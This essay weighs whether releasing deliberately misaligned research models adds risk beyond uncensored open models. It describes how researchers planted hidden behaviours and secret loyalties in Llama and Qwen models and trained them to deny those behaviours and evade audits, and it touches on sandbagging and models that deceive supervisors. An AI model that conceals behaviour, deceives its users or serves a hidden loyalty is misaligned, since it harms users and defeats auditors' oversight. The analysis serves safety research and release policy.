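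These statements include no comparison between the researchers' models and the uncensored ones that anyone can download. The limited-parameter finetuning team came closest when it argued, in a separate passage on the broader effects of its work, that an attacker who has a model's weights can already fine-tune it to do anything, so the new method enables no harm that ordinary fine-tuning didn't. The team applied this argument from availability to its method, not to its misaligned models.

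The checklist may be part of the reason. It asks about misuse risk and safeguards, and a researcher can answer it without knowing that uncensored models exist. Some researchers may also have thought the comparison too obvious to write down. Either way, the argument from availability is mostly one that other people can make for these researchers, and the releases are not evidence that anyone checked it.

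### How the two arguments fail

The arguments from weakness and availability are easy to confuse because they support the same conclusion today, but either can be true without the other. OpenAI used both for gpt-oss. Its safety advisers concluded that even after hostile fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b did not reach the "High" level of biological, chemical and cyber capability in OpenAI's risk framework, which is an argument from weakness. The comparison with other open models was an argument from availability. In the symbols above, weakness means that *m* is small, and availability means that *m* is no greater than *b*.

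The assumption of weakness is the more likely one to fail as base models improve. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed a lot. On OpenAI's test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and the leading models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. These scores don't show that open models are dangerous in a laboratory, because answering written questions is different from getting an experiment to work. But it is no longer safe to assume that an open model is weak just because it is open. OpenAI's researchers warned in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar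 pace.

A misaligned version of a strong open model could leave malicious users no better off if an uncensored version of the same model was available. They could do a lot of harm with the misaligned model, but they could already do that harm with the uncensored one.

Even while models are still weak, a misaligned research model can supply something that the uncensored ones lack. If a company published a misaligned version of a model whose weights it had kept private, other people could strip out any remaining refusals and try to train away the bad habits. They would then have a base model they couldn't get anywhere else. Something similar could happen if a developer had filtered dangerous material out of its training data and a researcher, wanting a realistic example of misuse, trained the model on that material and published the result. The published models described above don't seem to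 fit either case, since their makers mostly started from ordinary open models.

The arguments also cover different harms. The argument from availability is about people who want to use a model for their own purposes, for whom uncensored models are a good substitute. Hubinger's group was answering a worry about what a misaligned model might do by itself. Uncensored models don't pose the same risk, because nobody trained them to deceive their users. If research models stop being weak, the argument from availability can still show that criminals gain little from them, but not that they are safe for everyone else who might end up running one.

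## The view that misaligned research models bring dangers of their own

The argument from availability doesn't apply to a shopkeeper who only wants a contract reviewed, because a misaligned research model is more dangerous for the shopkeeper than an uncensored one. People who take this view therefore think uncensored models are the wrong comparison, however many of them there are.

Nobody seems to have fully set out this view for models that researchers have already published, but parts of it date from 2023 or earlier. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, warns about deliberately training dangerously capable models, "even for use as safety research artefacts". It compares some of this work to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023)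 draws the same comparison and argues that such work may be prudent only with strict safety procedures, oversight and responsible sharing of information.

The warnings in both papers mainly concern dangerous abilities, whereas the published research models mostly have bad habits and no new abilities, so extending the warnings to them takes further argument. The case for doing so rests on harm to deceived users, concealment, the possibility of models with aims, and attackers who want to deceive other people.

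### Users who mean no harm

Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues trained a chatbot to write insecure computer code. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), when one of them asked it for three philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs should enslave humans and rule the world. People who hold this view worry about such hostile answers to innocent questions. But anyone who gets an answer like that will probably delete the model. The insecure code is more likely to do damage, because a programmer might not notice the flaw, and the people who later use the program would be harmed.

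The formula for marginal risk in the previous section, *m* − *b*, assumes that users choose whichever tool serves them best, but people who don't know that a model is faulty can't do this. The harm to them depends on how many people use the model for real work, how often the bad behaviour appears and how much damage it does each time, whether or not uncensored models are available. Suppose that 20 small businesses each gave a faulty model 50 contracts a year to review, and it missed an important clause in one of every ten. That would make 100 bad reviews a year, minus those an ordinary model would also have got wrong.

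The best answer is that these models probably have almost no users. Researchers publish them as research models, alongside papers that describe what is wrong with them. A shopkeeper has no reason to choose a version of Llama 3.3 with a planted defect when the original is free. This answer is strong, but it becomes weaker if copies circulate without the description.

A cautious user might also test a model before relying on it. One harmful request is often enough to identify an uncensored model, but testing works badly on a model that denies its hidden behaviour when asked, as the AuditBench models do, or that behaves normally whenever someone seems to be supervising it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small Qwen models to encourage extremist users to take harmful actions in favour of one politician, and testers who didn't know which politician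 could hardly tell these models from ordinary ones.

Researchers who hide a behaviour in a model usually also publish a description of it, so it stays hidden only from people who haven't read the description. That answers much of the worry about concealment. But if the model hides the behaviour well, the description may be users' only protection, so losing it matters more than it would for a fault they could discover by using the model.

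### Models with aims of their own

Unlike an uncensored model, a model with a harmful aim could cause harm without a malicious user. It would need only someone to run it and give it tools, such as a student or a company trying out new software.

Some of the research aims to build models with more realistic forms of misalignment. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* described a lack of strong evidence about dishonest AI systems that "actively trick or fool their training processes or human operators". One example was a model that performs well in training so that its developers will deploy it, and then pursues a different objective. To study this failure closely, researchers have to build a model that resembles it. The closer the resemblance, the more reason there is for caution about putting the model on a public hub. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that such research on more advanced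 systems might uncover capabilities much worse than anyone expected.

The published models described so far don't seem to be close to this, since their makers mostly taught them habits by example. Researchers can also study deception with models that couldn't carry it out on a large scale. A weak model that fools an even weaker supervisor in a simulated office may show how deception develops, but it doesn't make a real takeover more likely. Some experiments need only a harmless stand-in. To test whether reviewers catch sabotage, for example, a team could train a model to plant a bug that deletes one worthless file.

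These precautions work because the models are weak or the behaviour is harmless, and that may not remain true as open models improve. This argument describes the worst outcome of the four but has the least support from today's models.

### Covert loyalty

The argument from availability assumes that a malicious user wants a model that does what they ask. An attacker might instead want other people to use a model that secretly works for the attacker. An uncensored model would be useless for this, because it would do what its users ask.

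Researchers call this kind of behaviour a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises a 2026 paper, defines it as an undisclosed orientation, intentionally given to a model, toward advancing a particular actor's interests. The actor could be a state, a company or an executive. Both the triggers and the resulting actions can be narrow or broad. At the narrow end, a password might make the model insert a particular flaw into a program. At the broad end, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains, the attacker specifies only a general goal, and the model judges in each situation what would serve that goal and whether acting is worth the risk of detection.

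A broad secret loyalty would be a pursued aim in the sense used earlier. Lamerton and Roger's models fall somewhere in between, because they respond to a kind of user rather than a fixed password, but the researchers chose the models' behavior in advance.

Such a loyalty becomes more valuable as people hand more work over to AI systems. The research agenda cites models that serve military staff on classified networks and write large amounts of production code. It also cites a July 2025 case in which users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described this as unintended, so it doesn't meet the definition, but it suggests what a hidden loyalty might look like in a widely used product.

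Would an attacker want a research model for this purpose? *AI Integrity* (2026) compares the groups that might tamper with a model:

| Who might tamper | Why | Resources | Likely way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Geopolitical competition, spying, sabotage | Almost unlimited money and very high skill | Hacking, recruiting insiders, compromising suppliers |
| Insiders at an AI company | Ideology, a grievance, recruitment by a foreign power | High skill, but limited to their own access | Direct access to training systems and data |
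| Terrorists | A political agenda or military advantage | Moderate skill and little money | Planting bad examples in public datasets |

(The fourth group is misaligned AI systems, which might tamper with training themselves.)

The greatest concern in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is people with access to the training of major models and states that have secretly placed insiders in AI companies. These insiders and states have little need for a published model, because altering a model that millions of people already use would serve them better than persuading people to download an altered Qwen.

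Attackers without inside access could train their own secretly loyal models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that people who can fine-tune a model, particularly a leaked or open one, are in a similar position to its designers. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, developers can already train basic secret loyalties into open-weight models. A published research model would also be loyal to someone other than the person an attacker wanted to promote. The attacker would have to remove that loyalty and install another, which is probably harder than starting with a clean base model. Defenders would also know what to look for in a published model.

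The method for making a misaligned research model could be more useful to an attacker than the model itself. Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty needed far more training data than a simple password-style trigger, and somebody with little money or expertise might save time by following instructions that already work. A reader of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* commented that the technology seemed "very dual use", meaning it could help attackers as well as defenders. One co-author, speaking only for themselves, agreed and suggested that researchers could make prototypes and publish what they learned without describing how they made them.

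The agenda recommends releasing research models as shared infrastructure, with standards for responsible disclosure. The limited-parameter finetuning team did nearly the reverse, withholding its riskier models but supplying the code and data needed to reproduce its results. If the method is what helps an attacker, the team withheld the less dangerous part. Lamerton and Roger took a middle course. Their paper gives the exact training settings and describes the kinds of conversation they trained on, but their forum post, also called *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, offers further details of the data and the scenario only on request. Keeping the method private also makes it harder for other researchers to check the result or vary the experiment.

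### The comparison with pathogen research

In 2011 two teams announced that they had made strains of influenza, derived from the H5N1 bird flu virus, that could spread between mammals. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but had never been seen to spread this way. Evans and Pence recount in *Gain of Function Research and Model Organisms in Biology* that security experts criticised the papers as a blueprint for bioterrorists. Over the following decade, critics also worried that repeating the experiments elsewhere might cause a laboratory accident and a pandemic.

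In one online discussion of alignment research, a critic of misaligned research models asked why people call them "organisms" and not "blueprints". The critic compared building them to testing atomic bombs to prepare for nuclear proliferation.

The worry about giving others a blueprint applies to AI better than the worry about accidents. Unlike an escaped virus, which spreads from person to person, a model file does nothing until somebody runs it. *Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?*, whose author was thinking aloud and did not yet endorse the idea, similarly argues that accidental release is less likely than in biology, but that publishing a misaligned component would make it easier for a malicious person to build a misaligned system. Its hypothetical example is a piece of a network that somebody could plug into an otherwise harmless training run. Adapters are the nearest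 existing equivalent, but they are much less versatile because each works only with its own base model and that model's close relatives. But the published models didn't have to leak, because the researchers uploaded them on purpose.

Evans and Pence identify a tension in the defence of the influenza experiments. Supporters argued that ferrets, the animals used in the tests, resemble humans closely enough for the results to help with vaccines and surveillance, but played down the danger by pointing out that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between humans. Researchers who build misaligned models can run into the same problem if they claim that a model is realistic enough to teach them about future AI but not realistic enough to be dangerous.

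The trap is easier to avoid in AI, because a model can develop misbehaviour in the same way as a dangerous system without having that system's abilities. A one-billion-parameter model can show emergent misalignment and still be too weak to do much harm. Evans has similarly argued that weakened influenza viruses could answer some of the same questions.

The usual reply to the comparison with pathogen research is that dangerous models will arise anyway. A new pathogen probably won't appear if nobody makes it, but companies are already training increasingly powerful AI systems, and some of those may turn out misaligned whether or not anyone studies the problem. On this view, a small, deliberately misaligned model adds little danger and lets researchers find out whether their remedies work before they need them. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* similarly asks how anyone could test a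 remedy if such experiments were off limits.

Some evidence supports this reply. Betley told Quanta Magazine that his team's discovery was "like a totally accidental finding", and OpenAI didn't set out to make the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. But the contrast with biology is less sharp than the reply implies. Influenza researchers also argue that they are anticipating what nature might do, and Evans and Pence acknowledge that some mutations tested in these experiments later appeared in human viruses and informed a vaccine.

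Even if the reply is right, it justifies making misaligned models more clearly than it justifies publishing them. A team can learn from a model that stays on its own computers, although other teams then learn less. The reply also depends on how likely models are to become misaligned without being deliberately trained to. Someone who thinks this is very unlikely, and that even a small misaligned system could do great damage, has good reason to object to the experiments.

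The argument that misalignment could arise by accident doesn't work for secret loyalties, which are intentional by definition. A defender of the research has to argue instead that attackers will eventually create them. The co-author who replied to the dual-use comment made this argument, writing that defences should be mature by the time such attacks appear and that practising on artificial examples was the best way to prepare them.

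### What the view depends on

Most people on either side could agree that a model which deceives its user is dangerous to that user. They disagree about whether such harm is likely from the models that researchers publish, and this depends on several matters of fact:

- Does anybody use research models for real work? Download counts can't settle this, because they don't distinguish a safety researcher from a shopkeeper.
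- Does the warning stay with a model when other people copy, compress or merge it?
- Do the planted behaviours appear in ordinary use? Lamerton and Roger's models showed theirs in about 70 per cent of test conversations designed to bring it out, but less reliably when an automated tester conducted the conversation more freely.
- Do any of these models pursue an aim when their usual route to it is blocked, or do they only repeat what they learned from examples?
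- How much time and money would a published model or method save an attacker who could otherwise train a secret loyalty from scratch?

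## The view that comparison with existing models is the wrong test

According to the argument from availability, a release is acceptable if it leaves malicious users no better off. Some critics reject this test for any AI model, misaligned or not. They object that it lets everyone who contributes to a danger excuse themselves by pointing to the others, and that releases that each pass the test can together create an unacceptable danger. They are mostly concerned with the companies that build the most capable models, several of which have written a comparison with existing models into their safety policies. But their objections are also relevant to researchers who might defend a misaligned model by saying that uncensored models already exist.

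### Other people's recklessness

The moral objection is that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own. Someone who drives through a village at twice the speed limit can't defend it by pointing out that others do the same. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an aviation company cut back on safety just because more people had died in a rival's aircraft.

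Other industries often set risk limits that don't depend on how risky competitors' products are. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, worry more generally that some new safety practices in AI may undermine established risk management. The international safety guide they draw on defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, so what competitors do has no obvious bearing on it.

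Some transport regulators do make comparisons. Williams and colleagues cite a European principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art. This tends to maintain standards because the baseline is good current practice. An AI company that compares its model with a rival's less protected one is using weak practice as its baseline.

The example of the speeding driver depends on dangers adding up, which may not be true of criminal misuse. A second speeding driver endangers pedestrians whom the first would have missed. But if two shops sell identical crowbars, a burglar turned away by one will buy from the other, so the first shop's refusal doesn't prevent the burglary. Whether other people's conduct matters therefore depends on the kind of harm.

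Williams and colleagues point out that accidental harms, such as bad health advice, probably grow with the number of people who use a risky model. If a company weakens its protections to match a rival's, more people will use weakly protected models, even though none is worse than the worst already on the market.

The risk of losing control also adds up across models. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping its developers' control, adding a second such model nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make each other worse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates marginal risk by first estimating how likely a harm would be without language models. It notes that loss of control has to be treated differently because it has no such baseline, presumably because the risk doesn't exist without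 AI systems.

Misuse is closest to the case of the two shops, but Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold before one model can fully substitute for another:

- Malicious people know that the less protected model exists. They may instead use the best-known model, in which case weakening its protections would help them.
- They can switch to the less protected model easily. Moving from a chatbot on a website to a model that they have to run themselves may be too much trouble for some.
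- They gain nothing by using the two models together.

They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) somewhat supports their doubts about the first two. It reports that removing a model from a hub is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although determined ones can still find copies. The best model available to a casual user may therefore be much worse than the best one that exists.

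Even where one model fully substitutes for another, people who each make this comparison can together reach a result that none of them wants. Suppose that five companies have each built a model that could help people make weapons, and each would keep its model private if the other four did the same. Each company reasons that keeping its model private would prevent nothing while the others release theirs, so all five release. Each has made the comparison correctly, but they were mistaken to treat the others' choices as fixed, when an agreement might have changed them.

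Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker gets mesothelioma, a cancer, after a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them would have been enough to cause it. Each company could truthfully say that its own failure to protect the worker made no difference, so the marginal risk from each mine is zero. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

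### How the baseline moves

Marginal risk depends on what the new model is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

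Comparing each new model only with existing ones can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose the most dangerous model available has a risk of 100 on some scale, and companies then release ten models, each 5 per cent riskier than the last. The tenth has a risk of 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163.

| Release | Risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
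| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |

Suppose ten models are released in turn, each 5 per cent riskier than the last. A rule that allowed an increase of up to 10 per cent over the best existing model would approve all ten. If the same limit were measured from a fixed starting point, it would block the second release, which is 10.25 per cent above that point. Under the moving rule, a company could not raise the risk by 63 per cent in one release, but it could do so over ten. Ten companies could also do so together by releasing one model each.

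The figures count only the risk from the most dangerous model, which is roughly right if malicious users all switch to it. If each release reached different users and harmed them separately, the ten releases would together add about 1,321 points of risk, bringing the total to more than 14 times its starting level.

Nobody can measure a model's risk precisely enough to apply a 5 per cent rule. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models, acknowledges that some of its tests have margins of error several percentage points wide, so a real increase of 5 per cent could go undetected. The paper recommends considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could gradually reach a high or critical level "even without any clear step change improvements".

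The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases from successive releases can compound into a substantial one, even when each looks acceptable. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They distinguish it from a race to the bottom, in which one company abandons a safeguard and others quickly follow to stay competitive. Open weights make the gradual increase harder to reverse, because nobody can recall a release to lower the baseline.

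A fixed baseline shows how far the danger has grown, but it can mislead about what one more release would change. Suppose someone considers releasing an eleventh model exactly as dangerous as the tenth, which anyone can already download. The eleventh is 63 per cent riskier than the starting point. But if malicious users can easily switch between the tenth and the eleventh, withholding the eleventh would prevent almost nothing, because the increase came from the earlier releases. A moving baseline would show how little the release changes.

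Deciding about a single release requires the moving baseline, while a government deciding whether the whole industry has gone too far needs the fixed one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* would let developers keep using both, but recommends that they state which baseline they are using, disclose more about what makes their models risky, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

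### Company policies and the EU code

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models:

| Company | Version | How the comparison enters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
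| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust a model's security level if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
| Meta | February 2025 | It treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
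| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It asks how much a model adds to public research and existing tools such as internet search |

Amazon's wording could describe a pre-AI baseline, since internet search is the only tool it names. Meta's wording, applied literally, leads to the same odd result as the asbestos problem. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model is critical, because a criminal who couldn't get one would use the other.

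Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025 by deleting a line that had made its protocols depend partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It kept the provision about security.

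OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the other developer lacks comparable safeguards, judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer, but the clause doesn't specify by how much. Williams and colleagues also doubt that anyone could confirm what safeguards another developer lacks, because companies find it hard to assess even their own models and keep some of their safeguards secret.

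Some of these clauses may already be out of date. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since October 2025. In a May 2026 document on how its practices fit California and EU law, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework, which contains its clause, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the clause may change. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This is closer to a fixed limit than to a comparison with rivals, although a company can change its own standards too.

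The signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a non-binding document connected to the EU's AI Act, include every company in the table except Meta, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Williams and colleagues think the code's sixth commitment, on security, lets companies compare their models with open ones. That makes sense if security means keeping the weights from thieves, who have no reason to steal a model when they can download an equally capable one. Williams and colleagues are less sure whether the code allows the same comparison for safety, which covers the protections on a model that people are meant to use.

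None of these rules was written for a university group's misaligned model. According to a Frontier Model Forum report on its members' practices, such frameworks typically focus on a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. A small model that reviews contracts badly falls far outside that set, so researchers who publish such models mostly have to decide for themselves whether comparison with existing models is good enough.

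### Why people defend the comparison

Without a baseline, nearly every tool looks dangerous. An eight-billion-parameter model can write a phishing email and explain how a lock works, but so can a literate person with access to a library. Someone who asks only whether a tool could contribute to harm would also have to object to search engines and chemistry textbooks. Williams and colleagues are among the sharpest critics of comparing a model with its competitors, but they still call the general practice of measuring marginal risk "a sensible approach".

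An absolute limit would avoid this problem if anyone could tell when a model had reached it. Aviation regulators can use a limit of one in a billion partly because engineers have long records of how aircraft fail. Williams and colleagues observe that AI catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little evidence for estimating their probability. Two models can still be compared on the same test, even if nobody knows how either score translates into deaths. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) also propose comparing systems when the true outcomes are delayed, expensive to find out or unknowable.

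Their proposal is for an organisation that replaces an existing process with an AI system. The old risk disappears when the new one arrives, so the change in risk is the difference between the two. A model published on a public hub is added to the others and replaces none of them. The comparison therefore works as well for a published model as for a replacement only if the people who might do harm with it would otherwise have done the same harm with another model.

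Defenders also point to the benefits lost when a harmless model stays private. Open weights help outside researchers, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, having more people look at a model also makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find its flaws. For models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the extra risk, according to the report, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. A rule that ignored what was already available would give up these benefits even when withholding a model protected nobody.

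These arguments support using comparison as a test, but they don't show that it should be the only one. A release that also passes an absolute test, as OpenAI argued gpt-oss did, is much harder to object to than one that passes only the comparison.

### Research models and the limits of the excuse

Even someone who accepts the comparison can't justify every release by pointing out that uncensored models exist. The comparison requires a particular uncensored model that is at least as useful to a malicious person for the same task and on the same hardware. A misaligned version of a company's private model would fail this test, and so would a model that researchers had taught dangerous skills that no public model has.

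Most published research models would pass this test on misuse, and the objection about small steps does little to change that. Each release adds roughly nothing to the most a criminal can do, so the risk is still 100 after ten of them. The increases in the table come from stronger base models, and critics of the comparison have more reason to worry about those releases than about the misaligned copies that follow.

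The comparison with uncensored models doesn't cover harms to unsuspecting users, but a moving baseline could still develop among the research models. The first team to publish a model with a well-hidden loyalty would have no similar model to compare it with, whereas the tenth could describe its model as a tiny addition to the other nine. Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 models with hidden behaviours at once, so a team publishing one more can already make this argument. The argument does no harm while hardly anybody uses the models, but if people began to use them, the total danger would matter more than how much the latest model added.

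The point about cooperation also applies more to research models than to uncensored ones. Thousands of people upload uncensored models, many under pseudonyms, and nobody could realistically get them to agree to stop. A safety researcher who withholds a model is unlikely to persuade them to do the same. Far fewer groups build deceptive models, and many of them read and cite one another's work. They could agree on how to label models with hidden behaviours, or on which ones to share only on request, and one group's restraint might well influence the others in that case.

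Many people in AI safety want companies to keep their safeguards even when a rival drops its own, so it would also be awkward for them to defend their own releases by saying that worse models are already available. Their releases differ in an important way, because a small research model raises the baseline by little or nothing, while a frontier model may raise it a lot. But a company could say that its model was only slightly riskier than its rival's, and safety researchers who rely on the same form of argument will find it harder to object.

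In at least one case, OpenAI's researchers were more cautious than a comparison with existing models required. They made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, similar to the uncensored models anyone could already download, and other versions trained to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They published none of the weights and described their methods only in general terms. Releasing the versions with extra skills might have added danger beyond that of existing models, but releasing the one without refusals probably would not have.

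A principle from safety engineering applies here. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that many industries have a middle band in which a risk is acceptable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Comparison with existing models helps researchers decide whether to publish, but under this principle they must also consider how to publish. Turner and colleagues, for example, compressed their training data, a precaution that took almost no effort.

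Another easy precaution is to make people fill in a form before they can download a model. It would not stop a criminal, who can lie on the form or use an uncensored model instead. But a shopkeeper looking for help with a contract would probably go elsewhere if the form asked them to describe their research.

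## A marginal-risk assessment of one published research model

Whether uncensored models make a research model redundant depends on the harm in question, who would cause it and what they would otherwise use. People who leave these unstated can agree on the facts and still judge the same release differently. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for setting them out. It is adapted from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to defend.

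### Six steps for judging added risk

Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat. The assessor names one kind of misuse, the people who might attempt it and the resources they have, since a lone hacker and a state agency would use the same model differently.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people already do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal.
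4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains after those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with the help of the models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly criminals will take them up.

One of the team's two examples was the automated search for security flaws in software. Attackers had tools for this search long before language models existed, and defenders can run the same tools to find and patch flaws first. The team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at it with open models, and judged the added risk to be low. They made that judgement in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not shift the advantage to attackers.

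The other example was fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made these possible for years, but once someone fine-tunes an open image model to depict a particular person, almost anyone can use it. Many such models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. These models had already harmed people, and the team judged the added risk considerable, but thought websites could still act against models built specifically for this purpose.

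Anyone can download the models in both examples, but the judgements differ because the alternatives and the defences differ. Kapoor and colleagues also used their steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though being incomplete didn't make them wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues designed the method for intentional misuse and set aside scenarios in which an AI system takes over. They also note that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of, and that it doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't settle a decision to publish. Applying it to a misaligned model extends it beyond misuse, because the model may harm its own user with no attacker involved. This is reasonable if an accident can count as a threat. It requires more care with the baseline, though Kapoor and colleagues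 allow for baselines other than the present state of the world.

### The attacker's gain as a formula

In a case of misuse, the fourth step compares the same two quantities as the argument from availability: the research model's usefulness for a task, *m*, and that of the best alternative, *b*. Both depend on the particular attacker, and *b* should count only models that the attacker can get at similar cost in money, hardware, time and skill. In one line:

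added help = max(0, *m* − *b*)

The table applies the formula to three tasks, with invented scores out of 100.

| Task | Best uncensored model at similar cost (*b*) | Research model (*m*) | Added help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing phishing emails | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| Finding flaws in software | 40 | 38 | 0 |
| Writing slanted policy articles | 50 | 56 | 6 |

The research model scores slightly worse on average than the uncensored model, at 49.7 against 50, but it still gives a propagandist some additional help. Comparing only the averages would miss this help, and comparing the research model with no AI at all would overstate it. If the propagandist would score 20 unaided, the research model would appear to add 36 points, but 30 of those were already available from the uncensored model.

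The cost condition can also change the answer. Suppose the uncensored model that scores 60 for phishing costs $200 a month to run, and a fraudster can spend only $20. If the best uncensored model for $20 scores 45 and the research model also costs $20, the research model adds ten points for this fraudster and nothing for one who can pay $200 a month.

Added help does not always lead to added harm. A filter that catches phishing emails by their links will catch them whichever model wrote the text, so ten points of extra help might not lead to any extra victims. Harm also depends on the number of attackers, which the formula leaves out.

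### What AuditBench published

The hidden-loyalty model from AuditBench is a good test of the method because it could plausibly harm people in more than one way. Sheshadri and colleagues used four training methods for each of 14 behaviours, so four of their 56 models were trained to favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The team planted each behaviour by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in one of two ways. The first used 6,000 conversations. Half showed the fictitious assistant PRISM-4 displaying the behaviour, and half were ordinary conversations that taught the model to act normally the rest of the time. The second used 40,000 invented documents about researchers discovering the behaviour in PRISM-4. Although these documents only described the behaviour, the model displayed it when a prompt told it to be PRISM-4.

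The team also taught concealment in two ways. It either trained the model on rewritten conversations that gave nothing away or used a method that learns from good and bad examples, with the original confessions as the bad ones. Combining the two ways of planting with the two ways of concealing gives four versions.

Alongside the models, data and pipeline, the team released an automated investigator that tries to work out what is wrong with each model. It also made versions on a smaller base model. The paper identifies this as Qwen 3 14B, but the March 2026 post by Sheshadri and colleagues announcing the release mentions Qwen3-32B. The Hugging Face account that holds the models has listed 154, including many with "32b" in their names. One of these names refers to sandbagging on research (deliberately doing poor work), which is not among the paper's 14 behaviours, so the account seems to hold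 more than the paper describes.

At least some of the models are adapters. The main file on Hugging Face for *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep*, a version of the model that grows peppier, is a 3.31-gigabyte adapter. Llama 3.3 70B takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a user has to get the base model separately and attach the adapter. The name suggests that this version never had the concealment training. If so, people can download an AuditBench model from before that training as well as the finished one.

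Three people could run the loyalty model with quite different results:

| Threat | Who suffers | What the model replaces |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious person wants its help | The malicious person's victims | The best uncensored model at similar cost |
| An innocent person uses it without knowing what it is | The user, and people who rely on the user's work | Other altered models from strangers |
| Someone gives it tools and it causes harm that nobody asked for | Whoever its actions affect | An ordinary model working as an agent |

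### A malicious person who wants help

The malicious person could be a fraudster who needs phishing emails or a propagandist who wants articles favouring Russia. Both can already do this work with an uncensored model, and the existing risk is high. Defences such as email fraud filters and platforms' removal of coordinated propaganda mostly act on the model's output and don't depend much on which model wrote it. They are therefore about the same for the research model as for the uncensored one, so the comparison depends on *m* and *b*.

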